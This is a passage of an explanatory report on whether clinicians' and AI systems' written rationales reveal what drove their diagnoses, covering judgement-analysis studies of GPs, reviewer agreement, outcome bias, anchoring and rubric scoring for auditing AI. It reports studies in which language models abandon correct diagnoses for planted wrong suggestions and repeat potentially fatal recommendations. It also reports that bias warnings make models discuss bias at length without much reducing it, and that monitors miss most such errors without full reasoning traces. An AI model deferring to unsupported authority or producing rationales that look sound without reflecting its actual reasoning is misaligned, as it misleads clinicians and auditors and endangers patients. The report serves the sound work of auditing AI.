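Smoking was unusual because doctors disagreed about whether it should count for or against prescribing. It raises the risk of heart disease, and 11 doctors said it made them likelier to prescribe, but 19 said it made them less likely. Some of the 19 thought that treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient smoked, some wanted to withhold the drug until the patient stopped, and some asked why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves. In the regressions, smoking had a significant negative weight for 11 doctors and a positive one for three.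 Many of these doctors could evidently report an influence that they hadn't learned from a textbook and that a doctor might hesitate to put in a chart.

### A denial is more reliable than a claim

When Evans and colleagues plotted each stated weight against the fitted one, the points formed a triangle. Cues that a doctor rated near zero usually had fitted weights near zero too. As the stated ratings rose, the fitted weights spread out, and the cues with the highest ratings had anything from a large effect to none. So a doctor who said she had not used a cue was probably right, but a doctor who said she had used one may have been wrong.

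Part of this asymmetry arises because the doctors used few cues. About two-thirds of the fitted weights were not significant, so a doctor who said that a randomly chosen cue made no difference would usually be right. Many of the actual denials were also easy to get right, because 44 of the 105 concerned the patient's occupation or personality, which hardly influenced anyone.

The stocking experiment gave the opposite result, since shoppers denied a real influence. The results probably differ because the GPs were asked about a list of facts that any doctor would recognise as possible reasons, whereas the position of stockings on a table doesn't seem to be a reason for anything. Denials may therefore be fairly reliable for recognised clinical findings and unreliable for influences that a doctor would never think of as reasons. The words "heart failure" in the breathless woman's triage entry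 could be an influence of the second kind, so her doctor's denial that the entry had any effect would be weak evidence that it had none.

A doctor who leaves a finding out of a note is also not denying that it influenced the decision, because doctors writing notes don't have to address every finding the way the GPs had to address every cue on the list.

### What doctors looked at and what they used

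If the weights doctors state don't match the ones they used, the stated weights may instead reflect what the doctors paid attention to. Harries and colleagues (2000) report two studies that suggest this in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*.

In the first, 32 GPs saw sets of policies describing how they and other GPs prescribed, and each had to pick out their own. Some policies came from the regressions and others from what the doctors had said about themselves. The GPs were no better at recognising their own stated policies than their fitted ones. A doctor's failure to recognise her fitted policy is therefore hard to interpret, because she might do just as badly with weights she had stated herself.

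The second study is more informative. Thirty GPs made prescribing decisions again, but this time the computer hid each piece of information until they asked for it, so the researchers could record which cues each doctor chose to see. The doctors' choices of what to look at resembled the influence ratings they had given, but not the actual influence of each cue on their decisions, as measured by judgement analysis. Harries and colleagues suggest that doctors may know how much they attend to each piece of information, and report this when asked about its influence.

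A doctor can consider a finding without it affecting her decision. The breathless woman's doctor might look up the BNP, think about it and write it down after she had already settled on heart failure, when no BNP result would have changed her mind. She would remember looking, but she couldn't tell from memory that the result had made no difference. Harries's thesis also found support for a second explanation, that doctors' stated weights reflect an ideal model of how the decision should be made. Both explanations can be true, since a doctor's idea of what should matter will affect what she looks up.

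### Objections to the method

A weight that isn't significant may still be above zero. With 130 cases and 13 nearly independent cues, a standardised weight has to reach roughly 0.13 to be significant if the model explains half of the variation in a doctor's ratings. A doctor who gave family history a small but steady weight of 0.08 would usually fall short and be counted as not using it. As a group, the doctors probably did use it a little, because seven of the 33 had significant positive weights and none had significant negative ones, while chance alone would produce about one significant positive weight. "Only 7 of 33" is therefore a low estimate of how many doctors used family history at all. The mismatch with diabetes doesn't depend on this threshold, because the doctors rated the two cues equally but the cues' average weights differed.

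Fitted weights also depend on the range of values in the cases. Every imaginary patient had a cholesterol level between 6.5 and 8.0 mmol/l, and a wider range would probably have made cholesterol look even more important. The interviewer described both ends of each range before asking for a rating, so the doctors at least knew which range they were judging.

A linear equation adds up the effects of the cues, but a doctor may combine them differently, and how much this matters depends on the doctor's rule. Suppose a doctor gives a rating of 100 when a patient has both recent surgery and unequal calves, and 0 otherwise. If each finding is present in half of the cases, independently of the other, the best linear equation is Ŷ = −25 + 50X₁ + 50X₂. It predicts −25, 25 or 75 for patients with neither, one or both findings, whose true ratings are 0, 0 and 100. These predictions are inaccurate, but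 the equation still shows that both findings matter and explains two-thirds of the variation in ratings. The method fails badly when a cue counts in opposite directions for different patients. If a high BNP made a doctor more likely to order the scan in patients without known heart failure and less likely in patients with it, the two effects could cancel, and the fitted weight would be near zero even though she used the cue every time.

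Morris and colleagues make a related criticism of research from the 1970s and 1980s, which assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their own participants chose that way. The others used short cuts, such as relying on one attribute, and researchers who overlook them can misjudge how well people know themselves. Short cuts don't seem to explain the mismatch among GPs, however. Harries tested whether it was an artefact of linear modelling and rejected that explanation, along with the idea that doctors know their own policies but can't put them into words.

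That second idea had some support from research in which people recognised their policies instead of stating them. Harries reviews two experiments in which Reilly and Doherty found that students could pick out their own policy from among other people's far more often than chance. She objects that the researchers took no account of how similar the policies were. A student could find their policy easily by knowing only that they cared about one thing nobody else did. This would show some self-knowledge, but not accurate knowledge of all the weights.

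The cases were artificial. Most of the GPs completed two sets of 130 patients and the interviews in about two hours, which leaves less than half a minute per patient. That pace may have led them to use fewer cues than they would in practice. Because the cues varied independently, they also appeared in unfamiliar combinations, so a doctor who normally treats one finding as a sign of a whole cluster could no longer rely on it.

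Comparisons between written cases and more realistic ones are fairly reassuring. Harries cites a study in which rheumatologists judged disease activity in real patients and later in written versions of the same patients, and their judgements correlated at about 0.9. Agreement was much lower for diagnoses of ear infection, with a kappa of 0.45. Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, gave 34 experienced nurses and 63 students the same 25 cases on paper and then on a patient simulator, a mannequin with a bedside monitor. The experienced nurses relied more on breathing rate with the simulator than on paper. But across the whole group the median weights barely changed, going from 0.275 to 0.280 for breathing rate, for instance, and from 0.245 to 0.236 for level of consciousness. A simulator is not a real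 patient, but these nurses didn't switch to different cues when the cases became more lifelike.

The GP evidence also comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. The 1995 article and the main studies in the thesis used the same Plymouth volunteers, and the 2000 article appears to have used them too. These volunteers were about a quarter of the doctors the researchers had written to. Harries describes a study of other doctors with similar results, in which 89 physicians assessed rheumatoid arthritis. The researchers used each physician's stated weights to predict that physician's own judgements. For 49 of the 89, weighting every cue equally would have given a better prediction.

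### What a list of findings can tell an auditor

When a doctor diagnoses heart failure and cites swollen ankles and a high BNP, an auditor learns that she thought those findings relevant and probably that she looked at them. The auditor can then check the findings against the record and ask whether they support the diagnosis. But her citing them is only weak evidence that they drove her decision, because a colleague who knew the diagnosis but not how she reached it could have written much the same list from general knowledge of heart failure.

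Doctors who give similar rationales may also have weighed the findings differently. Harries found that GPs agreed with one another more in the policies they stated than in the ones they followed. If two doctors both cited the knee operation, the swollen calf and the low oxygen, an auditor comparing their notes would see agreement, even if only one of them would have ordered the scan without the swollen calf.

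Judgement analysis can reveal a difference between the findings doctors say drove their decisions and the findings that did, but only as an average over many cases. It can't establish which findings drove a doctor's decision in a single case. Few doctors will rate 130 hypothetical patients for an audit, but an AI system can, so auditors can use the same design to test its rationales.

The Plymouth results also suggest a problem with crediting an AI for naming the same findings that an experienced doctor says settled the case. If the doctor is like the Plymouth GPs, she will name more findings than influenced her decision, and neither she nor the auditor will be able to tell which ones did.

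## Can a reviewer spot faulty reasoning by reading it?

Trained reviewers agree only modestly about whether a diagnostic error took place, and hardly at all about the kind of thinking behind it. Yet when hospitals review a missed diagnosis, they count on a colleague being able to see from a doctor's notes where her reasoning went wrong, even if she doesn't know what drove her decision. Anyone who grades an AI's rationale by reading it relies on the same ability.

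### What counts as a diagnostic error

A diagnosis can be wrong without anyone having made an error, because some diseases look like others at first. Singh, Giardina and colleagues, in *Electronic health record-based surveillance of diagnostic errors in primary care*, therefore looked for missed opportunities, cases where the information at the visit should have been enough to pursue the right diagnosis. Suppose the breathless woman turns out to have a clot. Her doctor's first guess of heart failure was reasonable, but the missed opportunity was that her knee operation and swollen calf should have led to a scan. Without the operation or the swelling, the same wrong diagnosis might not count as an error.

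Their reviewers were physicians from other institutions, who practised on 25 to 30 records before starting. Two reviewers independently read each record and filled in a structured form covering symptoms, signs, the clinician's assessment and the decisions made. The reviewers didn't know the study's aims or whether a computer search had flagged the record as suspicious. A third reviewer settled disagreements.

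Singh and other researchers later developed the Safer Dx instrument, a questionnaire for this kind of review. The reviewer first rates a series of statements, for example that the history suggested another diagnosis the clinician didn't consider, or that nobody acted on a warning sign. The reviewer then judges whether there was a missed opportunity. This order makes the reviewer look at each part of the work before judging the whole.

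Even with training and a form, the reviewers in the primary care study agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.37. They disagreed about 285 records, and the third reviewer found an error in 29.8% of those. In these records, which number about 85 and account for close to half of all the errors in the study, one of the two trained physicians had seen no error.

The formula for kappa is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

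Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept their own mix of answers. Suppose both reviewers find an error in 60% of records and they agree on 70% of records. By chance they would agree on 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so kappa is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers each fault 5% of an AI's rationales and agree on 92%. Of every 100 rationales, they both fault one, and each faults four that the other passes. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16.

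### Bias or missing knowledge?

Researchers also disagree about why doctors make these errors. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry and others emphasise cognitive biases, which *Clarifying the muddle* describes as unconscious processes that depart systematically from optimal reasoning. Medical writers have named more than a hundred, including anchoring and search satisficing, which means stopping the search once a plausible explanation turns up. On this view, doctors need habits that interrupt the bias. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* reports that making clinicians list alternatives before they commit to a diagnosis has shown promise against anchoring.

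Geoffrey Norman of McMaster University and others put more weight on gaps in knowledge. Norman (2016) accepts that experimenters can induce biases in doctors but argues that nobody has established how much biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. He concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits.

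A reader often can't tell the two causes apart. The breathless woman's doctor may have stopped looking after seeing "heart failure" in the triage entry, or may not have known that the risk of a clot stays high for weeks after a knee replacement. Either way, the note would mention the ankles and the BNP but not the knee. A reminder to consider alternatives might help a doctor who stopped looking, but it wouldn't inform one who didn't know about the clot risk.

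With an AI system, an auditor can at least ask separately about a fact missing from the rationale. If the model correctly explains the risk of clots after knee surgery, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason it left that risk out.

### Thirty-seven physicians look for biases

If biases can be recognised in a written case, doctors who know them well should find the same ones. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* with 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members presumably know more about biases than most doctors. Each physician read eight ambiguous cases and chose from a list the biases they thought were present. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and an incorrect one in the other half.

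Kappa for the individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, so the physicians agreed about as often as they would have by guessing. They named about twice as many biases per case when the outcome implied an error (3.45 on average) as when it implied a correct diagnosis (1.75). According to Jason Frank's review of the study, which Sherbino posted in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, the physicians saw a diagnostic error in 60% of the cases where the outcome implied one and 8% of the others.

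Some of that rise from 8% to 60% is defensible, since a bad outcome can be evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. The extra biases the physicians reported are harder to defend, because the outcome came after the reasoning they were supposed to assess.

The study is small, the cases may have lacked detail, and the literature doesn't define the biases clearly. Norman was also one of the researchers, so the study came partly from one side of the dispute. The study doesn't refute the cognitive bias movement, a possibility Frank raises in a review, because a doctor can anchor on a first impression without leaving any sign of it on paper. But the physicians failed to identify biases from a written case, which is the same task a reviewer faces when reading an AI's rationale and marking it "anchoring".

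### Reviewers who know how it ended

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) showed in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* that outcomes affect peer review. They collected 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

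Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The anaesthetists rated the version with the worse injury more harshly in 15 of the 21 pairs, by a statistically significant margin.

Asking reviewers to disregard the outcome probably won't stop it from affecting how they judge the reasoning. Baron and Hershey (1988) had people rate the quality of thinking behind medical decisions and gambles. The participants understood that they had all the information the decision maker had, and those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count. They still rated the thinking as better when things turned out well. A commentary on PSNet, a US government patient safety site, therefore recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers.

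Replacing human reviewers with a language model doesn't remove the problem either. In Wang and Redelmeier (2024), *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate 85% of the time when the patient later died and 0% of the time when the patient recovered. Those models are old, but anyone using a newer one as a grader should test it for this effect first.

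### Finding anchoring without reading the reasoning

Researchers can sometimes detect a bias by comparing groups of patients instead of interpreting notes. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) did this in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, for a situation very like the breathless woman's. They studied 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with known heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure when entering the reason for the visit, before the doctor saw the patient.

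If doctors anchor on the entry, those who see "heart failure" should test for pulmonary embolism less often. The researchers counted a D-dimer (a blood test for clotting), a contrast CT of the chest, a lung perfusion scan or a leg ultrasound as a test. They compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for factors including age, pulse, oxygen level, recent surgery, earlier clots, cancer and the severity of the heart failure. The table gives the adjusted results.

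| | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The bottom row shows that patients labeled "heart failure" turned out to have a clot about as often as patients without the label, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.23 to +0.36 percentage points. This is evidence against the explanation that nurses write "heart failure" for patients who are less likely to have a clot. Even at the low end of that interval, clots would be about a fifth less common among patients with the label, while doctors tested them about a third less often.

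The evidence for reduced testing is solid, but the evidence for delayed diagnosis is much weaker because it rests on very few cases. About 4,400 visits had the label, and the unadjusted rate of 0.05% for diagnoses in the emergency department works out to roughly two patients.

The label also wasn't assigned at random. Patients with it had more severe heart failure, and the records didn't capture everything the doctor could see, such as swelling in both legs. Ly and colleagues point out that a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tells the doctor the same thing, so the doctor may have been responding to the patient rather than the entry. Nearly all the patients were men. The researchers also think anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

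No reviewer could have found this effect by reading one chart. Among 100 patients with the label, about 91 go untested, and about 87 would have gone untested without it. Even if the label caused the whole difference, it changed the decision for only about one in 20 of the untested patients, and a reviewer can't tell from their charts which ones. The breathless woman could be one of them. Her recent operation makes the decision not to test her harder to defend, but it doesn't prove that the triage entry caused that decision.

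### The same patient with and without a wrong suggestion

Ly and colleagues had to adjust for differences between patients, but researchers testing an AI system can give it the same patient twice and change one detail. *MedEinst* (2026) contains such pairs. In one, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden chest pain, breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen. If he has previously had a collapsed lung, the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. If he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, it is pulmonary embolism. A system that gives the same diagnosis both times has failed to use the difference in his medical history.

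Other experiments plant a misleading cue. In 2024, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* reworded 1,273 exam questions to imitate common biases. Wang and Redelmeier showed that a case's opening sentence could determine whether a model listed an embolism as a possible diagnosis. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro listed it every time when the case began with coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with chronic lung disease.

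Newer models often resist such cues better, though not reliably. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, 20 times each. Each configuration received the case alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. An expert's version of the list included the right diagnosis. A misleading version omitted it and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Both versions came with instructions for the model to do its own analysis.

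After being given the misleading list, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting didn't get worse. Of the planted next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one run and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

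In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied who suggested a wrong diagnosis. Seven models read 1,035 cases piece by piece and gave a diagnosis. They were then given a wrong diagnosis, from either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training, and could change their answer or decline to give one. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' suggestion, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. When MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after the clinicians' suggestion, the new diagnosis matched that suggestion 97.2% of the time.

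Part of that gap came from differences in wording. For GPT-5-mini, the gap was about 14 points across the published results for all five sets of cases combined. It was 6.9 points when the researchers kept the earlier conversation and the wording fixed and changed only the description of the source. That is still a sizeable effect for a change that adds no clinical finding.

An unsupported assertion can sway a language model more than fabricated evidence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong answer or simply asserted that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that answer 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the assertion. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised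 the model's choice of the wrong answer by 71 percentage points over its usual rate, while attributing it to the patient raised it by 4.

Not every such shift is a fault, because a clinician has usually examined the patient and her opinion is evidence. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, the expert list raised the share of responses containing the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, nearly four times the loss from the misleading list. On those averages, showing the model a clinician's list helps if the list contains the correct diagnosis more than about 21% of the time. But much of that gain may be the model repeating a diagnosis the clinician already had. A hospital that wants the AI to catch what its doctors miss should care most about cases where the doctor's list is wrong, and in the experiment a wrong list made most of the models worse.

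A model that refuses to change its answer would also do well on a test that plants only wrong suggestions. With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a clinician's wrong argument 93.8% of the time, up from 54.3%. But when its initial diagnosis was wrong, it accepted a correction to the right one only 26.3% of the time, down from 86.4%.

### What a reader of the output notices

Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, could pick out the answers that the planted sentence had changed. Given guidance on what such reasoning looks like and the full reasoning trace of an open model, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers. When it read only the response that a user would see, it caught at most 32%. If 100 of 1,000 responses had gone wrong in this way, a reviewer like this one, at the same false alarm rate, would catch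 at most 32 of them and wrongly flag 45 sound responses. A clinician might do better or worse, but would generally also see only the response, because the companies behind the leading models generally withhold the full trace.

A model can also sound alert to bias without being much less biased. In Wang and Redelmeier (2025), *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, adding a warning about cognitive biases to the instructions made the responses of OpenAI's model 50% longer and increased how often they discussed biases more than 100-fold, but reduced measured bias by only 6.9%. A reviewer who gives credit for a paragraph about the risk of anchoring may be rewarding text that the instructions prompted.

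In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) both read models' reasoning and compared their diagnoses across three rounds of unfolding blood cancer cases. At least one bias or other process error was labelled in only 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of reasoning traces. Yet when a model's first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its third-round diagnosis was still not fully right 65.6% of the time, which the researchers call pronounced anchoring.

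That seems too strong. The third round demanded a much more specific diagnosis, and 50.8% of the diagnoses that had been correct in the first round were no longer fully correct by the third. The relevant gap is therefore about 15 points, and some of it must arise because some cases are hard in every round. A model that can't name a rare subtype of leukaemia in round three may lack the knowledge to do so, as Norman would suggest. To separate anchoring from lack of knowledge, the researchers would have needed to show the same model all the findings at once, without an earlier diagnosis of its own.

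### Do the human names fit?

"Anchoring", in close to its ordinary sense, is a reasonable description of some of these results. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models judged the urgency of emergency patients at five points in a conversation with a nurse, and their performance didn't improve after the patient's opening complaint.

The term "anchoring" fits the results of Fang and colleagues badly. Their models had already reached a diagnosis when the wrong suggestion arrived, so a model that anchored on its first impression would have kept it. The models that did worst gave up theirs, which "deference" describes better. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) stretches the term further. It retells the same clinical facts in different patients' voices and calls the resulting loss of accuracy "narrative anchoring", although no piece of information has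 to come first. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates anchoring with a single answer, in which a model diagnoses a seizure in a collapsed patient with known epilepsy despite an ECG showing complete heart block. The model may have fixed on the epilepsy, or it may have misjudged what the ECG meant.

Similar behaviour doesn't show a similar cause, as *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) also cautions. Linzmayer and Elhadad found signs that even one kind of error can develop in different ways. They took 40 traces in which a small open model had adopted the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. In traces that fabricated evidence, the chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through. In traces that simply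 asserted the answer, it reached that level almost three-quarters of the way through. The study didn't include ordinary traces for comparison, and models may settle on an answer late in those too. An auditor can more safely report the measured effect, such as "listed embolism half as often when the triage entry said heart failure", than diagnose a bias.

### Setting up a human review

Someone has to know the outcome to say whether the diagnosis was right, but the reviewers judging the rationale don't. One person can establish what the patient turned out to have, while the reviewers see only the rationale and the chart as it stood when the AI wrote it. They also shouldn't know whether the doctor accepted the AI's advice, since that hints at whether the diagnosis was right.

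Adding reviewers helps if each one is at least somewhat reliable. If kappa stands in for the reliability of one reviewer, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* independent reviewers as kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ). With the kappa of 0.37 that Singh's reviewers reached, averaging three reviewers gives a reliability of 0.64. It would take nearly 40 reviewers to reach that level if kappa were 0.044, the best agreement on any bias in the study by Zwaan and colleagues. So it makes little sense to ask a panel whether the AI was biased, but reviewers can use the chart to answer a question like "does the rationale account for the recent knee operation?" The audit should publish kappa for each question, along with raw agreement and how often reviewers found the fault, and drop questions on which they can't agree.

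Matched cases are better than a panel for finding out what influenced the AI. An auditor could run the breathless woman's record 20 times with "heart failure" in the triage entry and 20 times with "short of breath". Her history of heart failure would stay in both versions, so no clinical fact would be lost. If the system listed pulmonary embolism 18 times with "short of breath" and nine times with "heart failure", the triage entry would have a large effect on this case, however sensible each rationale looked. Repeating the test with many patients would show whether the problem is general. Some of the planted suggestions should be correct, so that the auditor can also detect whether the system ignores good advice.

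### How many rationales to read

If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen rationales and find no serious fault, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of serious faults is about 1%. This is because the chance of drawing 300 sound rationales when a share *p* of them all is faulty is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.0099. When no faults are found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of rationales read. At a hospital that generates 50,000 rationales a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 serious faults. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews with no serious fault found.

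This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious fault in the rationales they read. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 2%, and if they notice 32%, the highest rate GPT-4.1-mini achieved from visible responses, it rises to about 3%. An auditor can estimate the detection rate by mixing in rationales with known faults.

Reviewers who sample cases at random spend much of their time on sound rationales. They could instead review cases flagged by a trigger. In the study by Singh and colleagues, reviewers found errors in 20.9% of visits followed by an unplanned hospital admission within 14 days, compared with 2.1% of visits without a trigger. Triggers for an AI system might include a doctor overruling its diagnosis or a patient returning and receiving a different one.

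Flagged cases yield about ten times as many errors per review as unflagged ones, but they can't give the overall error rate, because most errors may be in the unflagged cases. If a trigger flagged 200 of 10,000 rationales, and the error rates matched those Singh and colleagues found, about 42 of the flagged rationales would be faulty, along with about 206 of the other 9,800. Reviewing every flagged case would then find only 17% of the faults. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor also has to sample the unflagged cases and weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases, which here gives 0.02 × 20.9% + 0.98 × 2.1%, or about 2.5%. Nearly all the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the unflagged group, where Singh and colleagues found 13 errors in 614 records, with a confidence interval of 0.1% to 3.3%. Reading more flagged cases would therefore do almost nothing to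 make the overall estimate more precise.

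## What does a high score on a reasoning rubric show?

Reviewers often disagree about whether a doctor's reasoning was biased, but they agree much more on narrow questions about what a note contains. Medical teachers put such questions into a rubric, a scoring guide for what earns each point, and use it to grade trainees' notes. Researchers now grade AI rationales in the same way, and some models get nearly full marks. But a rationale can get full marks and still miss the most dangerous diagnosis, because raters using the best-known rubric give points for stating reasons without checking whether the reasons are good.

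### How R-IDEA works

R-IDEA (Revised-IDEA) is a four-part, 10-point scale for scoring the assessment section of a hospital admission note. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was revised from an older tool that had the same four parts but didn't define what earned each score. Four physicians in New York read 90 trainees' notes over three rounds, discussed their disagreements about the ratings, and wrote the missing definitions.

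| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and terms that sum up the findings, such as "volume overload" |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | One point if the list or its order is only implied, or if it gives a category such as "cardiac"; two for named diagnoses in an explicit order |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | One point for one objective finding, two for two or more |
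| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

In the breathless woman's case, the AI's rationale earns four points for the summary because it includes a risk factor (her known heart failure), the complaint, a time course ("new") and a unifying concept (too much fluid). It earns two more for supporting heart failure with at least two findings, the swollen ankles and the high BNP. It gets no points for the differential or the alternatives because it names no other diagnosis. Its total is six.

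A strong rationale, one that scores 10, might describe a 72-year-old woman with heart failure and a recent knee replacement who has been acutely breathless since the morning. It would list pulmonary embolism first because of the operation and the swollen left calf, and worsening heart failure second because it would explain the swelling in both ankles and the high BNP.

Now suppose the AI keeps its original paragraph and adds, in one sentence, that pneumonia could also explain the fast pulse and low oxygen but is less likely than heart failure.

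| Part | AI's original paragraph | Strong rationale | Original plus pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The version with pneumonia gets full marks, although it never mentions a clot and nobody reading it would order the scan. A rater who had the chart might take off a point for leaving the knee operation out of the risk factors. But Schaye and colleagues worked without the full chart, so they judged whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected a supervising doctor to assess both.

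The scoring instructions also create a problem when the main complaint is itself a diagnosis, such as worsening heart failure. Raters may then accept a differential of what made it worse, for example missed medication or an abnormal heart rhythm. The triage nurse entered "heart failure" as the reason for this woman's visit. A rationale comparing missed tablets with a rhythm problem could therefore get full marks without addressing whether heart failure was making her breathless.

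A score of 6 or more counts as high-quality reasoning, so the AI's original paragraph just passes. To set this cut-off, each of the four physicians named the lowest and highest cut-offs and failure rates they would accept. They then combined the averages with the scores of 252 real notes by 30 trainees. The cut-off therefore depends partly on how well those trainees wrote, and there is no particular reason to apply it to a language model. Later researchers have used cut-offs of 7 or 8.

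Only 53% of the trainees' notes scored at least 6. Three raters scored 50 of the notes and agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (a measure of agreement on numerical scores, where 1 is perfect). Raters using the older tool reached 0.55 in a small trial. Clear definitions evidently help raters agree, but raters can agree perfectly that a note contains two reasons without asking whether a third should have changed the diagnosis.

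Medical teachers also use the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, which covers more of the diagnostic process and is meant for spoken case presentations. Its criteria include how well a trainee gathers information to test hypotheses, chooses tests and reflects on her own thinking. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that grading reflection works only if the speaker is sincerely describing her own uncertainty, and this is hard to assume of a language model.

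### AI reaches the top of the scale

In 2024, Stephanie Cabral and colleagues compared GPT-4 with doctors on the R-IDEA reasoning rubric. Twenty-one attending physicians and 18 residents each worked through one of 20 simulated cases in four stages, writing and justifying a differential diagnosis at each, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024). GPT-4 received the same instructions and did all 20 cases.

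MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reports median R-IDEA scores of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for attending physicians and 8 for residents. The researchers also found incorrect reasoning in 13.8% of GPT-4's responses (about 11 of 80), 12.5% of the attending physicians' (10 of 80) and 2.8% of the residents' (about 2 of 72). GPT-4 and the attending physicians therefore had nearly the same error rate. The residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores but also the fewest responses with incorrect reasoning, though this may simply be because they wrote less.

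Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview and compared its scores with the earlier ones.

| | Perfect R-IDEA scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 58.8% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35.0% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22.2% |

Full marks on 78 of 80 responses is a large improvement on GPT-4, but it leaves o1-preview's successors almost no room to score higher. Suppose a newer model got full marks on all 80. If it were no better than o1-preview, and the two models produced two imperfect responses between them, both would come from the same model about half the time. So 80 against 78 would be little evidence of progress. This is a ceiling effect, in which nearly every response gets full marks and the scale can't separate a good system from a better one. Two physicians agreed on 79 of the 80 scores for o1-preview, but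 that doesn't mean much either, since they had hardly any weak responses to disagree about.

On these same cases, o1-preview showed no significant gain in cannot-miss diagnoses. That comparison used only 16 to 18 responses per group, so it could easily have missed a modest gain, but the jump in R-IDEA scores isn't evidence of one.

How high scores go depends on the cases and the model. The pilot study *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* used ten rheumatology cases. The median score was 7.0 for residents, 7.5 for GPT-4, and 8.5 for a version of GPT-4 with extra training.

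Harder cases do not correct a scale that favours long answers. On a different set of questions, about managing patients, o1-preview scored 89% and physicians using conventional resources scored 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of a letter responding to the study, allenlimd says that raters on one of these questions could award 19 points across 22 items and took nothing off for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that lists everything will do well on such a question. R-IDEA is less open to padding because raters stop counting at two findings, but they also don't subtract points for a bad reason.

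### High marks for incomplete differentials

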